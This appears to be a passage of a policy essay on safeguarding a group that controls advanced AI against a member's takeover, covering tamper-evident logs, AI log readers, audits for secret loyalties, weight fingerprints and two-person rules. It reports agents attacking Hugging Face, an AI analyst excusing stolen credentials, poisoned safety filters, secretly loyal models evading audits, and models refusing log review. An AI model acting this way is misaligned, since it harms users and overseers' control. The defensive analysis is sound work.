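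If the operator keeps two versions of the record, the members can expose this by comparing their signed summaries with one another's and with those the machines relied on. If two summaries cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the signatures prove that he signed two different histories. He can't repair this later, because no proof of growth can show that one version extends the other. He has to keep the versions apart for as long as anyone might compare them.

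The comparison has to include every member. If the operator deceives one of nine members and only two, chosen at random, compare summaries, they have a 22% chance of noticing. If he deceives three, the chance is 50%. The members also have to compare the whole root, which is 64 characters long when written out. If they compared only the first eight characters, the operator could vary a meaningless detail in a false entry until those eight matched. This would take about four billion attempts on average, which an AI project's computers could make quickly.

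If he shows all nine members the same false log, they won't find any discrepancy by comparing their copies. They would detect the false log only by checking it against the summaries held by the machines.

Certificate Transparency's designers expected browsers and websites to pass summaries around and compare them, but hardly anyone built this, partly because a browser that asks about a certificate reveals which site its user has visited. Chrome settled for checking a small sample. Nine people who already meet every week could compare summaries much more easily.

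Accidents can also damage a Certificate Transparency log. In June 2021, a single bit was wrong in the hash of one of the more than 65 million entries in Yeti 2022, a log run by the company DigiCert. The most likely cause was a hardware fault, or possibly a cosmic ray. DigiCert had already signed a root that included the wrong hash when Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that monitors the logs, noticed that the entries no longer matched the root. DigiCert could not correct the mistake without contradicting its own signature, so it stopped adding certificates to the log. Websites kept working because their certificates were also in other logs.

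In one way this was a success, since an outsider found one wrong bit among tens of millions of entries. But the mathematics couldn't show whether the cause was a cosmic ray or deliberate tampering. A member who wanted to act unrecorded could break the committee's log on purpose and blame the hardware. The nine would need a rule that sensitive work stops whenever the log is broken. They would also need a second log, run by a different member, and a requirement that every order appear in both. If each log's operator has a 20% chance of joining a plot, independently of the other, the chance that both would join is 4%.

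### What happens to candour

A group with a sound log might want to record everything in it, including members' discussions. The best evidence on how recording discussions affects the people in them comes from the committee that sets interest rates in the United States.

The Federal Open Market Committee meets eight times a year. When there are no vacancies, its 19 members are the seven Federal Reserve governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional banks. Twelve of them have a vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help with the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did erase them, but kept the typed transcripts. Most members learned this in October 1993, while Congressman Henry B. Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. It soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones,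 after a five-year delay. Chairman Alan Greenspan had warned Congress that publication could leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The transcripts provide a very good natural experiment because they record how people talked when they thought nobody would ever read their words, and how many of the same people talked after learning that others would.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and found that members became more reluctant to disagree. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give counts from the same data. Voting members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposal in 48 of 325 recorded opinions (15%) in the 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992, and in 27 of 320 (8%) in the 32 meetings from 1994 to 1997. Formal votes against him fell from 35 to 13. The governors, who work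 in the same building as the chairman, cast 16 of the 35 earlier votes against him but only two of the later 13.

The governors' silence lasted. Calomiris (2020) reports that they cast 204 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993, more than the regional presidents did. Between 1994 and 2013 they cast four, while the presidents cast 72. Calomiris thinks members now settle embarrassing disagreements before the meeting starts.

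Swank and colleagues had predicted this from a simple model. Experts want to look competent, and competent people tend to agree, so experts like to hide their disagreements. If the public can read the transcript of the meeting, experts will argue elsewhere first and then present a united front. The memoirs of Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, describe such arguments. Greenspan used to visit the governors in their offices before each meeting, and later the governors had a frank discussion the day before, without the regional presidents. The model implies that when some members miss the real discussion, the decision is typically worse than if the whole committee had met in secret.

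Meyer joined too late to say whether these conversations began because of the transcripts. Swank and colleagues checked whether the later years were easier, with less to disagree about. That seems unlikely, since the committee changed interest rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one.

### Better prepared and less spontaneous

Fewer disagreements need not mean worse discussion. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, point out that a person who expects an audience may also prepare more carefully. They used software that sorts words into topics to compare what the 19 members serving in late 1993 said in the four years before the change and the four years after.

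In the part of the meeting where members debate interest rates, each member spoke about 30% more words after the change but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also used numbers 45% more. They apparently read out prepared remarks where they had once interrupted each other. Some of the difference may come from the transcripts, because staff began to edit them lightly after 1993 and may have removed small interjections. The economy also changed, which changed what members had to discuss.

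To get around these problems, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have less established reputations, so a published record should affect them more. They measured the gap between members whose experience at the Federal Reserve differed by 20 years. In the opening discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, newcomers increased their use of numbers by 48% relative to veterans and brought up a wider range of topics. In the debate on interest rates, where they had to respond to Greenspan, newcomers made 34% fewer statements and asked 52% fewer questions relative to veterans, and became somewhat less likely to voice dissent.

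The newcomers had become better prepared and more timid. Hansen and colleagues then measured whose topics the other members later took up, and found that newcomers gained influence after 1993, especially over Greenspan. They conclude that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. Influence over topics is only a rough sign that a member said something useful, but it is evidence against the idea that the meetings became a formality.

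Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, studied a much longer period, covering 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008 and 5,570 individual recommendations. They too found less disagreement after 1993, particularly among governors. They also built a model of what each member knew, wanted and cared about, and used it to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. Transparency made members more accurate in recessions and less accurate in booms, with a net improvement. The main reason was that members who leaned towards high or low interest rates suppressed that leaning to look competent. This result favours openness, but it depends on the model's account of what the right policy was.

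*Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (Gardner and Woolley, 2017) examined transcripts from 1978 to 2007 and found that the committee's leadership affected its discussions more than transparency did. The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Open disagreement fell after 1993, but it is much less certain that decisions got worse.

### Colleagues are a different audience

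All of this concerns publication. The members of the Federal Reserve's committee could always hear one another, and the 1993 change meant that outsiders would read their words five years later. In a controlling group, a member's rivals could read the log the same afternoon, while the public might never see it. Publishing nearly all records of AI research is a separate proposal, meant to protect outsiders.

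Members would therefore worry less about looking foolish and more about revealing too much. The effect on candour might be smaller than at the Federal Reserve for ordinary technical questions, but it is probably larger for anything that involves a colleague, because a rival who learns that a member doubts him can act on it the next day.

*The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) provides slight evidence of this, even though everyone involved was in the same room. In the corrected figures, members without a vote disagreed aloud with Greenspan's interest-rate proposal 19.3% of the time, and members with a vote 11.8%. The rate of dissent in the official vote was 7.5%. Members seem to have been more careful when their disagreement counted for more, though Meade also suggests that some may have thought their differences too small to justify a dissenting vote.

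The simplest response is to record what members do with the AI but keep only ordinary minutes of their conversations with one another. The Bank of England reached a similar compromise for its interest-rate committee. According to the journalist Hays, the Bank followed the advice of Kevin Warsh, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, and publishes transcripts of the second day of each meeting several years later but leaves the first day's discussion unpublished.

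But talking to an AI is partly a conversation too. An official on the invented committee who doesn't understand a safety test might rather ask the model than admit it to her eight colleagues. If they can all read the question, she may not ask it, or she may ask a commercial chatbot that the log doesn't cover. One such question wouldn't do much harm, but if all nine members get into the habit, using an outside AI stops being suspicious and no longer helps the others spot a member who is plotting.

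The committee could let members seal some requests for a month. Until then, the log would hold only a hash of each sealed request, computed with a random string added so that nobody could guess the contents. When the month ended, the others could check the revealed text against the hash. This works for embarrassing questions, but it is a poor idea for the project's best model, because a member could ask it for a strategy against the others and have a month to act before they found out. A safer way to allow some privacy would be to give every member private use of a much weaker model and keep an unsealed log of every request to the strongest one. The nine would then have to keep revising which models count as weak enough as newer models overtake older ones.

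## Reading the record and checking the AI for secret loyalties

Even an intact log is useful only if somebody reads it, and no member of a controlling group could read more than a small fraction of it. If the hypothetical committee's log gains a million entries a day and each takes a minute to read, the committee would need more than 2,000 full-time readers. The members will therefore have to rely on AI assistants to read the log and flag what deserves their attention.

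An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how long the record can be. In July, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, and its partner Redwood Research assigned three investigators to the case for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, the journalist Albergotti (2026) estimated that the transcripts alone were as long as roughly 10,000 novels. The investigators gave much of the reading to what METR called "often-unreliable AI agents".

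### A thousand false alarms for nine real ones

Suppose that ten of the million entries matter. An AI monitor flags 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it produces

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

About one alarm in 112 is real, even though the monitor correctly clears 99.9% of innocent entries. If a person needs ten minutes to check an alarm, checking the day's alarms takes 168 hours, or 21 people working eight hours each. A monitor that caught all ten violations would add one true alarm. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, because one alarm in 12 would then be real.

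These assumptions are generous. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on logs of AI agents that human reviewers had already labelled for misbehaviour. With the false-alarm rate at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task and about 80% of cases of agents hiding their abilities. On the committee's log, a 5% rate would mean 50,000 false alarms a day. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet good enough when it is important to catch nearly every case. The study also did not test whether auditors can spot people giving agents improper orders, which may be easier or harder than spotting misbehaviour by agents. Two of the models tested, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs. A different prompt would probably have fixed that,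 but a committee would want to check before relying on them.

A slower and more expensive AI reader that sees the member's whole history could reduce the workload by checking every alarm first. If it forwards 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 8 real and 50 false alarms remain, which a few people could check in a day.

This works only if the two AI readers make different mistakes. In the Hugging Face investigation, according to Albergotti, one AI analyst failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. Another AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board". The board was an unauthorised message board where the attacking agents were plotting. An AI reader could make the same mistake if the executive on the committee writes that her colleagues have approved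 an instruction. The reader should check any such claim against the committee's record of votes.

People have to check the alarms that remain, and an alarm about the executive shouldn't go to her own staff. Suppose two of the other eight members are her accomplices. If each alarm goes to one of the eight at random, there is a 25% chance that an accomplice receives it and dismisses it. If it goes to two of them at random and either can keep it open, the chance that both are accomplices is about 4%. But the chance that at least one accomplice sees the alarm, and can warn her, rises from 25% to 46%. A short deadline for checking alarms would limit what she could do with the warning.

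Reading entries at random is a poor way to catch rare violations. If the staff read 1,000 random entries a day, they have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the ten that matter. But the dangerous categories may be small enough to read in full. If only 400 entries a day change the training data, the system instructions or the weights, people can read all of them, whether or not the monitor flags them. Random samples from the rest are still useful, because reviewers who see only flagged entries soon lose their sense of what ordinary use looks like.

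A careful member would also spread a plot over many requests that each look like normal work, so the AI readers have to group entries by person and by project over several months. Suppose the other members think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the executive is planning a capture, and they find a request that a plotter would be 1.5 times as likely to make as an honest member. That request raises the chance only from 0.1% to 0.15%. Twenty such requests multiply the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and raise the chance to 77%. This calculation assumes that each request is independent evidence, which is often wrong. An honest member with one unusual project could easily make twenty unusual requests for it, so the true figure would be lower.

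### Nine members need more than one reader

Reading at this scale takes a lot of computing power, and whoever supplies it has some influence over what the readers can find. METR's investigators relied on OpenAI, the company they were investigating, for both access and computing power. Hall and Thompson recount that OpenAI raised the investigators' limit in stages from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes.) METR praised OpenAI's cooperation, but a less willing company could have refused to raise the limit.

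If the average entry in the committee's log is 20,000 tokens long, which is modest for a session with an AI agent, the log grows by 20 billion tokens a day. A member who can process 400 million tokens a minute can read a day's entries in 50 minutes, while one limited to 4 million a minute needs about three and a half days and so falls further behind every day.

Suppose the executive can search the log faster than her colleagues can. By breakfast she knows which of them asked the AI about her, who is preparing for the next vote and who seems to be wavering. They may not find the instruction she gave on Friday until the middle of the following week. The log would then mostly help her watch her rivals, much as Beria could listen to colleagues who couldn't listen to him. A rule that all nine may open the log doesn't prevent this. They also need the same search tools, the same access to older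 entries and the same allowance of computing power, and no single member should be able to change these.

It is expensive for each member to have a separate AI read the whole record. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, one complete reading costs $20,000 a day, and nine cost $180,000 a day, or about $66 million a year. The members could save most of this by sharing one AI reader, but that reader might be loyal to one of them.

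*A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to the training process could compromise the monitor itself. It cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a safety filter, and weakened the filter so little that testers could miss the change. The risk is greater when the people who train the models also supply the monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that AI companies often build their monitors from their own internal models.

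Having nine copies of one model read the log wouldn't reduce the risk that a fault in the model makes it overlook the executive's violations. If there is a 20% chance that the model has such a fault, there is a 20% chance that all nine copies have it. With three separately trained models, each with an independent 20% chance of such a fault, the chance that all three have one is 0.8%. The committee could use models from other companies, or older ones from before anybody had a motive to tamper with them. It could run them on its own machines so that the log never left the building. But these models would probably be weaker than the project's best one, so they might miss violations that it would catch.

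Each member should choose at least one reader, because people don't look equally hard for every loyalty. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes this point about the US government. The executive branch has every reason to look for models that favour an AI company, but not for models that favour the executive branch itself. Every institution currently positioned to evaluate frontier models is part of that branch. Similarly, the executive on the committee has little reason to check whether an AI is loyal to her, but the other eight members have good reason to check.

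### A loyalty that is already in the model

If someone trained a secret loyalty into the model before the log began, or through a channel the log didn't cover, the entries will look normal until the model acts on that loyalty. Even then, they may look like ordinary advice that happens to suit one member.

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) use the word "principal" for the person or group that a secretly loyal model serves. They note that researchers can already train simple versions of these models that auditors don't detect if they can only talk to the model. They also mention a frontier model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. An alignment audit should find this kind of behaviour, although it doesn't prove that anyone meant to make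 the model loyal.

An alignment audit requires access to the model's weights, training data, code and change history, as well as interviews with the model. With the weights, auditors can run the model as often as they like and examine its internal activity. The training data may contain the examples that taught the model a secret loyalty. The code determines which data the model learned from and which behaviour the training rewarded. The change history shows who altered any of these and when, and lets auditors compare the model before and after a suspicious change.

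After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked for similar access for investigators of AI misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data with AI. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the data to see how those parts affected the model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues for evaluators with lasting, deep access to a developer. These evaluators would verify, among other things, that training didn't reward a model for subverting its developers. The paper is about AI that pursues its own goals, but an audit for loyalty to a person needs the same records.

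The auditors shouldn't rely on the suspect to supply those records. *AI Integrity* (2026), which examines how attackers could tamper with a model's training, lists insiders among the threats because they can reach the training systems and data directly. According to the paper, insiders are limited mainly by their own access and expertise. The executive on the committee is less limited than an ordinary employee because she can tell other people, or AI agents, to do what she can't do herself.

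### How well audits work

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could uncover a model's hidden objective. One group trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded it in training, even where its scoring was mistaken, and to conceal this objective. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed.

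This suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team had restricted access, so differences in skill or luck could also explain the result. The teams also knew they were playing an auditing game, which gave them a reason to keep looking, whereas people auditing a real model may stop after finding nothing for a week.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested loyalty to a person more directly by training models of three sizes to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and was considering a harmful act that would help the politician, the model encouraged the act. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The training worked about equally well at each size. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

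Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without using their weights. They tried five ways of prompting a model to reveal its loyalty, with 30 replies for each combination of method, model and level of prior knowledge. When the auditors didn't know whom the model served, they found the loyalty in 0% of the replies, even if they knew what triggered it. When they knew the politician's name, the best result was 17%, from questioning the middle-sized model directly. For three more models, trained on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples, no method did better than 3.3%. An automated auditing agent did little better. Its scores reliably separated the loyal models from ordinary ones only when it was given both the politician's name and the trigger.

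These percentages are shares of replies, so they slightly understate the auditors' chances of finding the loyalty. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of revealing it, an auditor who collects 30 replies has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. But replies to similar questions aren't independent. Lamerton and Roger also already knew the right answer when they checked each success by hand. A real auditor, without that knowledge, would have to distinguish the three or so true confessions in 30 replies from anything the model made up.

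A controlling group does have the advantage of a short list of suspects. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each possible principal with each possible trigger, at about 20 audits per pair, but they think a broad search would require far too many audits. With 200 triggers, testing 10,000 possible principals would take 40 million audits, while testing nine would take 36,000. Auditors could also give the model identical cases and change only the name. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes a weekend project that did this with one small model. Direct questions revealed nothing, but the model was noticeably more lenient towards one company than another in the same situation. One model tested over a weekend is weak evidence, although the method is quick enough to try on all nine names. It would miss a loyalty to somebody outside the committee unless the auditors had added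 that person to the list.

Searching the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had a small AI model read 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and rate how worrying each one was. It gave its top rating to five poisoned conversations when 12.5% of the set was poisoned, three at 6.25% and one at about 3%. Each time, it also gave that rating to two harmless conversations. The samples would on average contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the rater probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them.

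On a large training set, false alarms would again outnumber true ones. Suppose 50,000 of 100 million conversations are poisoned, and the rater flags 40% of the poisoned ones and 2% of the others. It flags 20,000 poisoned conversations and about 2 million harmless ones, so roughly one flag in a hundred is correct. But auditors of training data need to find only one poisoned conversation to start an investigation, and reading 300 flagged conversations gives them a 95% chance of finding one. Lamerton and Roger's loyalties needed tens of thousands of examples, whereas a simple trigger phrase needed fewer than 1,000. They warn, though, that a more sophisticated attacker could prepare data that looks harmless to a rater. The auditors would then have to find the loyalty in the model itself.

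In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested audits on a wider range of hidden behaviours. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses after each attempt. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best tool, which used another AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue.

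Tools that looked inside the model did worse than the best prompting tools. The three teams that succeeded with access to the weights in 2025 also had the training data, and they were people with time to interpret what they found. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their AI investigator often had good evidence but failed to interpret it. The results also varied greatly with how a model had learned its behaviour. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22%, and the investigator did worse with most tools than with conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing tools on only one kind of model can create false confidence.

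A committee could commission several audits. If each had an independent 58% chance of finding a secret loyalty, two would find it 82% of the time and three 93% of the time. The real improvement would be smaller, because a loyalty that one auditor misses is more likely to be missed by the next. It would help if the teams used different methods and answered to different members. For now, a clean audit should make the nine somewhat less worried about a secret loyalty, but it can't rule one out.

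### Is this the model they audited?

The committee also needs to know that the model in use is the one that passed the audit. The auditors can compute a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the weights they examined and enter it in the shared log. The data centre's machines then hash each model before loading it and run it only if its hash matches the one in the log. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and a machine can hash 2 gigabytes a second, the check takes about 17 minutes.

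The fingerprint has to cover everything that can change the model's behaviour. Lamerton and Roger trained their loyalties into adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that engineers can attach to a finished model. The main file could therefore match its fingerprint while an adapter supplied the loyalty. Engineers also convert weights to a less precise format to make a model cheaper to run. This changes the fingerprint even though the model behaves almost exactly as before, so the auditors would have to repeat the conversion and log the new fingerprint.

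A machine under the executive's control could hash the approved file and then run a different one. Some chips make this harder by using a key built into the hardware to sign a statement of what they have loaded. The members could also compare the running model's answers with the audited copy's answers to the same prompts. That would expose a crude substitution but probably not a narrow loyalty, since Lamerton and Roger's models answered ordinary questions almost exactly as the originals did.

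A matching fingerprint shows only that the auditors examined this model, and they may still have missed something. The fingerprint also goes out of date as soon as anyone trains the model further. If the project updates its model every week and an audit takes a month, the members will always be using a model that nobody has finished auditing.

### Models are becoming harder to oversee

All of this may get harder. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published what it had learned from testing frontier models before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence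 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company has relied partly on reading this reasoning to check on them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how much models can do without written reasoning and how far they can control its content. OpenAI acknowledges these are imperfect measures but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

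This trend is most serious for a controlling group's audits and AI readers. A model's written reasoning is one place a secret loyalty might appear, and a person can use an AI reader's written reasoning to check why it dismissed an alarm. The trend affects the record of the members' own conduct much less. If the executive orders a change to the training data, the log contains her order and the changed file whether or not the model writes out its reasoning.

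### Planting violations to test the readers

The members can plant violations to find out what their readers miss, since missed violations raise no alarm. An auditor enters a harmless order that breaks the rules, such as an instruction to train a dummy model on biased data, and checks whether the readers flag it.

Suppose the auditor plants 59 of these and the readers miss none. If they really missed 5% of such orders, the chance of catching all 59 would be

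0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

or just under 5%. The result therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a miss rate below 5%. To support a rate below 1%, the readers would have to catch 299 out of 299. One miss among the 59 would spoil the original result, and the auditor would need 93 tests with no more than that one miss to support the same 5% limit.

The figure applies only to violations like the planted ones. Readers that catch every order to train on biased data may still overlook a change to the system instructions, so the committee would need a separate set of tests for each kind of violation, or 354 tests for six kinds. It cannot plant kinds of violation that nobody has thought of. AISI took a similar approach with a monitor that looks for cheating by AI models, testing it against examples that people had identified by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as minimum figures because the monitor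 may have missed other cases.

monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to verify that monitors cover every place where a company uses its AI internally, that they would detect a serious incident, and that they are trustworthy. Planted orders mostly test detection. They don't reveal a machine that sends nothing to the log unless the auditor plants some there, and a disloyal reader could catch all 59 and still ignore real orders from the executive. To check for that, the auditor can copy the planted orders and change only the name of the member who gave them. Running all 59 under each of the nine names takes 531 tests. If the readers catch every order from eight members but miss several from the executive, the committee should suspect the readers.

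The tests should include the people who check the alarms, since anyone who sees a hundred false alarms for every real one will start dismissing them quickly. Airport staff have the same problem when they search X-ray images for weapons that almost never appear. Some airports use software that inserts fake weapons into the images to keep staff alert and measure how many they miss.

Planted violations also give a real plotter an excuse, because she can say her order was only a test. Before each test, the auditor should log a hash of its description, as with a sealed request, and reveal the description afterwards. If the executive says on Monday that her Friday instruction was a test, her colleagues can look for a matching hash logged before Friday.

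## Requiring a second person for the most dangerous actions

An AI reader detects violations only after they happen, even if it catches every one. That is soon enough for most of what the members do, because the others can reverse a bad order later. But a few actions finish too quickly for the others to intervene or can't be reversed, so a second person has to agree to them beforehand.

Copying the model weights is the clearest example. Someone can copy the invented project's weights out of the building in 27 minutes. If a monitor flags the transfer after five minutes and a person needs half an hour to check the alarm, the copy is complete eight minutes before anybody acts. The committee can't then get the stolen copy back. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a similar problem with stolen nuclear material, which could be anywhere once it has left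 its site. Weights are even harder to recover, because a thief can hand back one copy and keep another.

A change to the model spec can be only partly undone. Anyone with access can restore the old wording in a minute, but that doesn't reverse what the AI agents did under the new wording. Agents that briefly take orders from the executive's office may need to open the data centre's door only once. Restoring the old text also doesn't remove what a successor model has already learned from training on the changed spec.

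A group can decide which acts need prior approval by comparing how long each act takes to do permanent harm with how long the other members need to notice and respond. On the invented committee, these acts would probably include copying the weights, loading them on a new machine, starting a training run, and changing the spec, the agents' system instructions or the logging software. Changing the list of approvers should also need prior approval, because a member who can edit that list on her own can approve her own orders.

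There are too many of these actions for the nine members to check themselves. If the project takes 400 such actions a day and a careful check takes 15 minutes, the checks take 100 hours, which is a full day's work for about 13 people. Trained staff would have to act as the second person for most of them, while the members kept a six-vote threshold for the rarest and most dangerous.

### What the second person has to know

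Nuclear forces have the most detailed rules for requiring a second person. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-101* (2020) forbids anyone to be alone in marked areas, called no-lone zones, where a person could tamper with a nuclear weapon or one of its critical components. Each member of a two-person team must have passed a reliability screening, completed nuclear safety training, and been assigned to the task. Each must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to recognise promptly when the other is doing something wrong or unauthorised. Anyone who sees such an act must stop it immediately and report it. Military personnel who ignore these rules break military law.

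Two-person rules once required only that a second person be watching. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history of the practice, describes a 1987 report on chemical munitions that asked for two people within sight of each other. Later Air Force rules also required them to be able to recognise a wrong act, as does the official definition in NIST's *two-person control*. By this standard, an official who can't read code doesn't qualify as the second person when an engineer changes the training data.

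Under the Air Force's rule, the opportunity to tamper is also a violation. If one person was alone with a weapon and could have damaged it, colleagues must report this even if nothing seems to have happened. But a team member may go to a lavatory inside the zone, because nobody can reach a weapon from there. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and the guard at the entrance can't count as the second person for somebody inside.

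Locks and distance help enforce the rule. In Titan II missile silos, the two launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both keys at once (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). The Air Force secures some storage areas with two padlocks and makes sure no one person can open both.

The rules for secret cryptographic keys are similar, and closer to what an AI project needs, because a spy can copy a key without taking it. *Two-Person Integrity*, a Navy training text, requires two authorised people to be present the whole time anyone is handling the keys. The container has two combination locks, and nobody may have both combinations. Counting the containers at the end of the day would reveal a missing key but not a copied one, so keys, like model weights, have to be protected while people are handling them.

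The two-person rule for nuclear weapons does little to protect anyone from a rogue president, so a controlling group needs a different rule that binds the people at the top. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes the authority to use nuclear weapons from the ability to use them. In the United States, the president alone has the authority, while officers further down have the keys and codes. The two-person rule divides the ability among several people, which protects the president's control by making it less likely that rogue officers could use the weapons without orders.

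Some countries come closer to requiring a second person. Lewis and Tertrais report that Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel tend to treat a nuclear launch as a collective decision, even where the prime minister could legally decide alone. They found no evidence that potential adversaries take these countries' threats less seriously. This is some reassurance for anyone who fears that shared approval is too slow for emergencies, though no country has tested it in a nuclear war. For the United States, they suggest a weaker rule that would require the president to consult three senior people if time allows, but would give none of them a veto.

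### Splitting a key nine ways

Two locks are enough for a team of two, but a group of nine that wants any six members to be able to act needs a different method. The group can encrypt the weights, which makes the file useless without a key of perhaps 32 bytes, and then split the key so that any six members can reconstruct it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979.

The method is easiest to see when any two of three people should be able to recover a secret number. Say the number is 7. A computer picks a slope at random, for instance 3, and draws the line

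y = 7 + 3x

It gives the three people the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their two points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone has a single point, and lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives nothing away.)

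For six of nine, the computer replaces the line with a curve that has five random coefficients:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here, s is the key. Six points determine the curve, but five fit every possible value of s equally well, so five plotters who pool their shares know no more about the key than an outsider does.

Any six members can act, and any four can block the rest by refusing, since only five would remain. On the invented committee, the four officials together could therefore stop the five executives. They could also abuse this power, for example by refusing to unlock the weights until they got something in return.

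Members can also lose their shares. If each of the nine has an independent 5% chance of losing one, the chance that at least four are lost, which would lock the weights permanently, is about 0.06%. If the key needed all nine shares, the chance of a permanent lockout would be 37%, because losing any one share would cause it.

Even when a key is split, the whole key exists on the machine that creates it and on any machine where six members later combine their shares. Whoever controls either machine could keep a copy. Newer methods avoid this by having the holders' devices create the shares jointly and each do part of the decryption, so the whole key never exists in one place.

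### When the second person goes along

If each of two people has a 5% chance of being corruptible, and neither influences the other, the chance that both are is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25%. Suppose instead that the second person goes along with a corrupt colleague one time in five, out of friendship, fear or a share of the proceeds. The chance is then

0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

or 1%, four times as high. The second figure is more realistic for two people who have shared an office for years.

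The risk is higher if the corrupt person can choose her approver. If each of ten colleagues has an independent 5% chance of being corruptible, there is a 40% chance that at least one is. If she can tell which one, the overall risk rises to 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. She may not be able to tell, and asking the wrong person would expose her. Still, choosing the approver at random takes almost no effort and prevents her from picking an accomplice.

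Security planners often neglect collusion. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts in which most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to several insiders working together. Yet in one database of crimes at guarded facilities, conspiracies made up about 10% of cases. The share would probably be higher in places with a two-person rule, since a thief there needs a partner.

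Their most famous case is the murder of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister. After she sent the army against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple in June 1984, officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused because she thought it would undermine her claim to be secular. On 31 October two of the guards, a longtime favourite of hers and a newcomer, killed her together. Most Sikh guards were presumably loyal, but these two shared a grievance, so the presence of one was poor protection against the other.

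An honest second person may also approve an action out of fear. On 19 December 2004, armed men took over the homes of two Northern Bank officials near Belfast and threatened their families. The gang targeted both men because the vault opened only if two managers worked together. The next evening the officials let the robbers in, and the gang stole £26.5 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the officials as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him. The gang needed to know who held the keys, which is a reason to keep the names of approvers secret or change them often. Requiring more approvers would also make coercion harder, because attackers would have to coerce every one of them.

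Casinos guard against collusion by pairing people who don't work together. Pedersen describes counts of the takings in which the second person comes from an unrelated organisation, often the state's gaming commission. The invented committee could pair an engineer who works for an executive with one who works for an official. The two might still collude, but they would answer to different bosses and owe each other fewer favours.

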